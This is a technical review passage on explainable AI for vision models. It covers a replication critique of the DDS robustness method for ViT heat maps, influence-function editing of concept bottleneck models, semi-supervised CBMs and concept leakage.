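Many of the published baseline scores were higher than those Kurek and colleagues measured. For GradCAM, another heat-map method, the original paper gives an mIoU of 0.58 under attack, while they measured 0.42 under attack and 0.41 without one. They also noticed that the original table follows a fixed pattern in all but two cells. Most heat-map methods score exactly 0.02 above the one before, adding DDS raises the score by exactly 0.03, and DeiT and Swin score exactly 0.01 and 0.02 above the ViT. Separate measurements on three datasets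 rarely differ by such regular amounts, and the replication found no such pattern. The replication's smaller, less regular numbers are the better guide to what DDS achieves.

The original code might explain the differences, but Kurek and colleagues never obtained it. They had to work from a demonstration notebook by one of the original authors and fill in the missing parts. When they wrote in January, the original authors replied that the notebook's code was outdated and that the version used for the paper would come out soon. Kurek and colleagues wrote again in April but had received neither the code nor a reply by the time they published.

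They also disagree about running time. Hu and colleagues call DDS "quite fast", at about 0.32 seconds per image, but in their own table this is the time for one noisy copy, and ten copies took 3.2 seconds. They suggest that repeating the process many times, for example 100,000, would make the method more robust. At that speed, 100,000 copies would take almost nine hours per image. In the replication, using two copies per image raised the running time for Transformer Attribution on the ViT from 56 minutes to about ten hours, on half of a high-end graphics processor. For GradCAM on DeiT, the time rose almost fourteenfold. Part of the delay came from code that denoised one image at a time, so a better implementation could reduce it.

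### Two theorems and a name

Kurek and colleagues checked the theory for the ℓ2 norm and could not verify two theorems as stated. Their correction to the theorem about labels only replaces ≤ with <, because the label might change when γ equals the limit.

Kurek and colleagues had more trouble with the main theorem. Its proof relies on "utility robustness", which the paper never defines. Protecting the top k patches requires finding the smallest divergence that breaks the required overlap. The proof instead minimizes over divergences that keep the overlap, and that minimum is zero because unchanged weights keep it. They substitute a formula from earlier work on certified heat maps.

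The original result seems to hold despite these objections. Searching over the weights that break the overlap gives exactly the expression that Hu and colleagues print, so the error is in how they state the condition. "Utility robustness" also appears to be another name for the requirement that D stay below γ.

The revised theorem has a mistake of its own. It accepts any noise for which σ² is at most the larger of two thresholds, although the steps leading up to it require σ² to exceed both. As printed, it would certify an ordinary ViT with no noise. The inequality should be reversed, as it is in the original.

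Their objection to the word "faithful" is harder to answer. They point out that the definition covers only stability and that DDS adapts an existing algorithm for protecting any classifier from attack, so they would call the result a "robust ViT". The broader standard they cite (proximity, connectedness and stability) comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different output. That standard doesn't obviously suit heat maps, but the objection doesn't depend on it. *FocusViT* (2026), which proposes another heat-map method for ViTs, also treats faithfulness and robustness as separate properties. It reports better faithfulness than existing methods but only "competitive robustness".

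The proof supports the objection, because it uses almost nothing about the ViT except that its attention and prediction come from the noisy image. A heat map of the brightest patches in the noisy image, averaged over the noise, would get the same kind of guarantee, but it would reveal no more about the ViT than a map that never changes.

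## Concept bottleneck models that can be edited or trained with few labels

A list of concepts can be as unstable as a heat map. Lai and colleagues demonstrate this with a label-free CBM, which needs no human concept labels. GPT-3 generates concepts for each class, and CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, replaces the human annotator. When Lai and colleagues changed some of the concept words and added slight noise to a photograph of an operating room, the concept "surgery" changed rank and the model's answer changed from "operating room" to "clean room".

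### Stability for concepts

Their remedy keeps SEAT's three conditions, with concept values in place of attention weights, and adds one for the explanation itself. If c̃ is the new list of concept values, then

V_k(c̃, c̃ + ρ) ≥ β for every shift ρ with ‖ρ‖ ≤ R

Suppose three concepts have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and k = 2. If each value can shift by less than 0.25, the third concept can't reach the top two. The condition requires a clear gap between the top k concepts and the rest, but it doesn't limit how far the values move when the photograph or the wording changes. Lai and colleagues tested this experimentally. When they replaced 10% of the concept words with synonyms, the concept values for bird photographs changed by 23% in an ordinary label-free CBM and by 1.2% in theirs. Both models classified about 74% of the birds correctly.

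Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, set a condition that does cover changes to the input. Their model computes its concepts from a ViT, and they apply the FViT definition to concepts instead of patches, so the top-ranked concepts and the prediction must stay nearly fixed when the image changes slightly. They again use DDS to satisfy this condition. On skin images under an attack of 8/255, DDS reduced the change in concept values from 41% to 16% and raised accuracy from 95.8% to 98.0%. DDS helped less on a set of Covid-19 CT scans, where it reduced the change in concept values only from 81% to 64%.

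### Three kinds of edit

Sometimes an explanation ought to change, because someone has found a fault in the data behind the model. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider three such cases:

- Correcting a concept label: an annotator marked a black-winged bird as brown-winged, but the photograph and its other labels are still useful.
- Removing a concept: a concept turns out to be spurious or irrelevant, so it has to disappear from every example.
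- Removing training examples: some records are wrong, poisoned or private.

In Koh and colleagues' example, a birder who corrects a concept value by hand fixes only that one prediction. The concept predictor will make the same mistake on the next similar bird. Retraining on the corrected data would fix the predictor, but retraining took almost five hours for the knee X-rays in the experiments.

Hu and colleagues instead estimate the retrained model with influence functions. These start from the trained parameters and use the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate how retraining on changed data would shift them.

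A model with a single parameter θ shows how this works. Suppose it has to be as close as possible to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each number z. The best θ is the mean, 6. Each number contributes a gradient of θ − z, and the curvature of the total loss, H, is 4. For a corrected number, the formula is

new θ ≈ θ − (new gradient − old gradient)/H

If 12 should have been 8, its gradient changes from −6 to −2, and the formula gives 6 − 4/4 = 5. That is exactly the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8. For a number that someone removes, the formula is

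new θ ≈ θ + (gradient of the removed number)/H

Removing 12 gives an estimate of 6 − 6/4 = 4.5, but the true mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. The estimate is wrong because the formula still uses the curvature of four numbers when only three remain. For a mean, the formula understates the change by the share of the data removed, which is a quarter here but would be only 3% if 3% of the data were removed, as in the main experiments.

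In a neural network, θ is a long list of parameters and H, the Hessian, is a very large matrix. The loss doesn't have the simple bowl shape of this example, so a correction is only approximate. H may also have no usable inverse. Hu and colleagues therefore replace H with a related matrix, add a small constant to keep it invertible, and speed up the calculation with EK-FAC, a method that treats the network's layers separately.

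### Why one edit needs two steps

The label predictor learned from the outputs of the old concept predictor. If correcting some labels raises the typical "black wings" value for crows from 0.6 to 0.9, the label predictor's weights, which were fitted to 0.6, may now be wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore edit the concept predictor first, run the training images through it again, and then adjust the label predictor to the new concept values.

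When training examples are removed, the label predictor needs two corrections, one for the missing examples and one for the changed concept values. The preprint has a misprint in the first correction, which adds the gradients of the remaining examples. In the example above, this would move θ from 6 to 7.5, away from the true answer. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an extension with Wang and Hu among its authors, uses the gradients of the removed examples, which gives 4.5.

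Removing a concept poses another problem because it changes the number of parameters. An influence function can estimate how a parameter changes, but it can't compare two models of different shapes. In the last layer of the concept predictor, each concept has its own row of weights. Hu and colleagues keep the removed concept's row but require it to be all zeros, so the concept's value is always zero.

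This works because the label predictor is linear: it multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results. If the values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 and the weights are 2, −1 and 3, the score is 3.0. Setting the third value to zero gives 0.6, and so does deleting the third concept. The padded model and the smaller one therefore make identical predictions, so the zeros can be deleted after the edit.

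### How close the edits come to retraining

Hu and colleagues tested the edits on knee X-rays, the bird photographs and a large set of celebrity faces. To test label correction, they changed one concept label in 3% of the training examples. To test concept removal, they removed one concept from the X-ray model and ten from the bird model. In a separate test, they deleted 3% of the examples.

| Data | Edit | F1, retrained | Minutes | F1, edited | Minutes |
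|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | Correct labels | 0.8825 | 297.77 | 0.8808 | 2.36 |
| Knee X-rays | Remove a concept | 0.8448 | 258.84 | 0.8403 | 2.36 |
| Knee X-rays | Remove examples | 0.8811 | 319.37 | 0.8797 | 2.50 |
| Birds | Correct labels | 0.7971 | 85.56 | 0.7963 | 0.65 |
| Birds | Remove concepts | 0.7811 | 87.21 | 0.7787 | 0.59 |
| Birds | Remove examples | 0.7838 | 86.20 | 0.7827 | 0.65 |

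The edits took less than 1% of the retraining time in every case, including the faces. The preprint's text gives a figure of 22–30%, which contradicts its table, and the published version of *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* from July 2025 still has both. Lin and colleagues report a speedup of more than 100 times, which agrees with the table.

The F1 scores are less informative than they look. Changing one label in 3% of the bird photographs alters only about 0.03% of all the concept labels, so an unedited model would probably have scored about the same as the retrained one, but the table doesn't include an unedited model. The scores do show that the edits did little damage. That matters because a version without EK-FAC scored only 0.8639 on the first X-ray test.

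Hu and colleagues ran a better test by removing concepts that matter. They used influence functions to rank the bird concepts, then removed up to ten from each end. Removing the most influential concepts lowered F1 by more than 0.025, while removing the least influential changed it by less than 0.005. The ranking therefore identifies concepts that the model relies on, which is evidence of faithfulness at the level of the whole model. The edited and retrained models stayed within 0.005 of each other.

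They checked the deletion of examples with a membership test, which is used to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given example. A higher score means the example looks more like training data. The average score for 200 training photographs was 0.0635 before their removal and 0.0521 afterwards, compared with 0.0495 for photographs the model had never seen, so the edit closed about 81% of the gap. Lin and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the method satisfies "the unlearning requirement", but it may not be enough for a patient who wants a record erased, because part of the gap remains and an average can hide individual photographs that are still easy to recognize.

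### Controllable CBMs

The main addition in Lin and colleagues' paper is a formula for new training examples, which subtracts their gradients where the removal formula adds them. For example, when 8 is added to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, the formula gives an estimated mean of 6.5, close to the true mean of 6.4. To test the formula on the knee X-rays, they held back 10% of the training data and added it later. The edited model reached an F1 of 0.8806 in 2.51 minutes, and retraining reached 0.8801 in 323.83 minutes. They also added a fourth dataset of 1,011 skin lesion images.

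Another of their tests reports the accuracy of the unedited model, which the main table omits. They gave 10% of the bird photographs wrong species labels, trained a CBM on the full set, and then used the method to remove the mislabeled photographs. Accuracy rose from about 77.3% to 79.6%, slightly below the result of retraining. When they removed the mislabeled photographs in ten rounds, each starting from the previous estimate, the final accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of retraining, so the small errors from each round evidently did not build up much.

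### Training with few concept labels

All of this assumes labelled concepts, and the bird dataset has about 1.3 million concept labels. Label-free CBMs depend on GPT-3 for the concepts. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) aim to avoid both that dependence and most of the labelling. In their setting, every training image has a class label, but only a small share have concept labels.

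They start from a concept embedding model, a more accurate relative of the CBM. An ordinary CBM passes one number per concept to the label predictor. A concept embedding model instead computes two vectors from the image for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the estimated probability p that the concept is present:

c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

For an image without concept labels, the method produces two sets of pseudo-labels. The first comes from the image's nearest neighbours, the labelled images that an image encoder places closest to it. Each neighbour is weighted by one divided by its distance. Suppose the three nearest birds are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first two have brown wings. The three weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the pseudo-label for "brown wings" is (10 + 5)/17.5, or about 0.86.

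The second set comes from concept heat maps. The method compares the vector for "brown wings" with the image features at each position, which gives a map of where the concept seems to appear. It then averages the map into one score and applies a threshold to decide whether the concept is present. An alignment loss penalizes disagreement between the two sets of pseudo-labels, and training minimizes

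L = L_task + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_align

where the first two terms penalize wrong classes and wrong concepts.

Hu and colleagues introduced the alignment loss because concept predictions often depended on irrelevant parts of the image. But the averaging step discards location. Moving all the bright spots in a "brown wings" map from the wing to the branch would leave the average, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Training may still produce sensible maps, but the loss does not directly reward them.

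### What 10% of the labels can achieve

Here are the results with 10% of the concept labels, next to a concept embedding model that had all of them:

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, 10% of labels | Concept accuracy, all labels | Task accuracy, 10% of labels | Task accuracy, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 90.88% | 96.39% | 67.67% | 79.82% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 96.48% | 95.91% | 89.77% | 87.00% |
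| Blood cells (WBCatt) | 93.98% | 95.33% | 99.68% | 99.71% |
| Skin lesions (7-point) | 73.67% | 77.15% | 70.09% | 75.85% |

Hu and colleagues report average gaps of 2.44 percentage points for concepts and 3.93 for the task. The concept figure matches the table, but the task figure there is 3.79. On birds, the dataset with the most classes, the loss is 12 points, well above either average.

They write that their method "outperforms all baselines" when labels are scarce, but this is true only for concept accuracy, not task accuracy. On birds, a label-free CBM reached a task accuracy of 74.31% without any concept labels, more than the semi-supervised model achieved even with 20% of them. On animals, an ordinary CBM trained on nearest-neighbour pseudo-labels did better than the semi-supervised model at every label level, for example 91.03% against 89.77% with 10% of the labels. On birds, the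 same kind of CBM had a task accuracy of only 9.84%.

The authors removed each set of pseudo-labels in turn to see which mattered. With 10% of the labels on birds, dropping the heat-map labels cut concept accuracy from 90.88% to 80.60% and task accuracy from 67.67% to 64.69%. Dropping the nearest-neighbour labels raised concept accuracy slightly, to 91.02%, and lowered task accuracy slightly, to 67.28%. The nearest-neighbour labels helped more when each species had only one labelled photograph, where dropping them cut task accuracy from 66.72% to 59.89%.

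The evidence that the heat maps highlight the right places is mainly sample pictures, such as a savannah sparrow with different regions marked for different concepts. A few good examples can't show how often the maps are right. Measuring how much of each "wing" map falls on the wing would provide much stronger evidence.

The authors also show that people can still correct the model. Changing one bird's wing colour to brown changed the prediction from Swainson's warbler to great crested flycatcher, and accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts. The label predictor therefore uses the concept values, but it may also use other information.

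### Information that the concepts do not name

Suppose a CBM usually gives "black wings" a value of 0.81 for crows and 0.83 for blackbirds. A reader would take both values to mean "black wings", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is called leakage, and it makes the list of concepts an incomplete explanation.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) find that leakage can be so extreme that random, meaningless "concepts" give competitive accuracy in CBMs built on an already trained network. This can happen because the label predictor can undo the random mixing of the network's features. If the network describes an image by two numbers, a and b, then two random mixtures such as a + 2b and 3a − b are enough to recover both, and the predictor can classify the image as if there were no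 bottleneck. *VLG-CBM* (2024), which proposes another way to train CBMs, describes such unintended information as an obstacle to faithful interpretation.

Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness as whether the predicted concepts match the true ones on the task's data, and they treat leakage separately. They show that a CBM can be unfaithful in this sense even without leakage. Consistent labelling errors are especially harmful, for instance when a vision-language model always labels "sky" and "clouds" together. Nearest-neighbour pseudo-labels could go wrong in a similar way, because a rare brown-winged crow tends to get the labels of its black-winged neighbours.

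None of the main experiments on stable, editable, controllable or semi-supervised CBMs measures leakage, but some of the semi-supervised results suggest that it may be substantial. On animals, the ordinary CBM with one labelled photograph per class got 29% of the concepts wrong but still identified 90.87% of the animals. With all the labels, it got only 3.5% of the concepts wrong but identified fewer of the animals, 88.71%. On blood cells, the semi-supervised model without heat-map labels got 42% of the concepts wrong and classified 99.51% of the cells correctly. Either the concept predictions carried information beyond the named concepts, or the errors were so regular that the wrong concepts still identified the class. Under either explanation, the concept names are a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

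Concept embedding models make leakage easier, since c⁺ depends on the whole image and can differ between two birds that both have black wings. Leakage also limits what an edit can achieve. Lin and colleagues suggest removing concepts that turn out to be discriminatory, but the model can still use the same information if other concept values carry it.

Hu and colleagues say that their medical model "mitigates the information leakage problem", but its design makes this doubtful. The model passes the ViT's image features to the final layer alongside the concepts, so information doesn't need to leak through the concepts. The concept values are weighted sums of those image features and the final layer is linear, so the model could give every concept a weight of zero and still make the same predictions from the image features alone.
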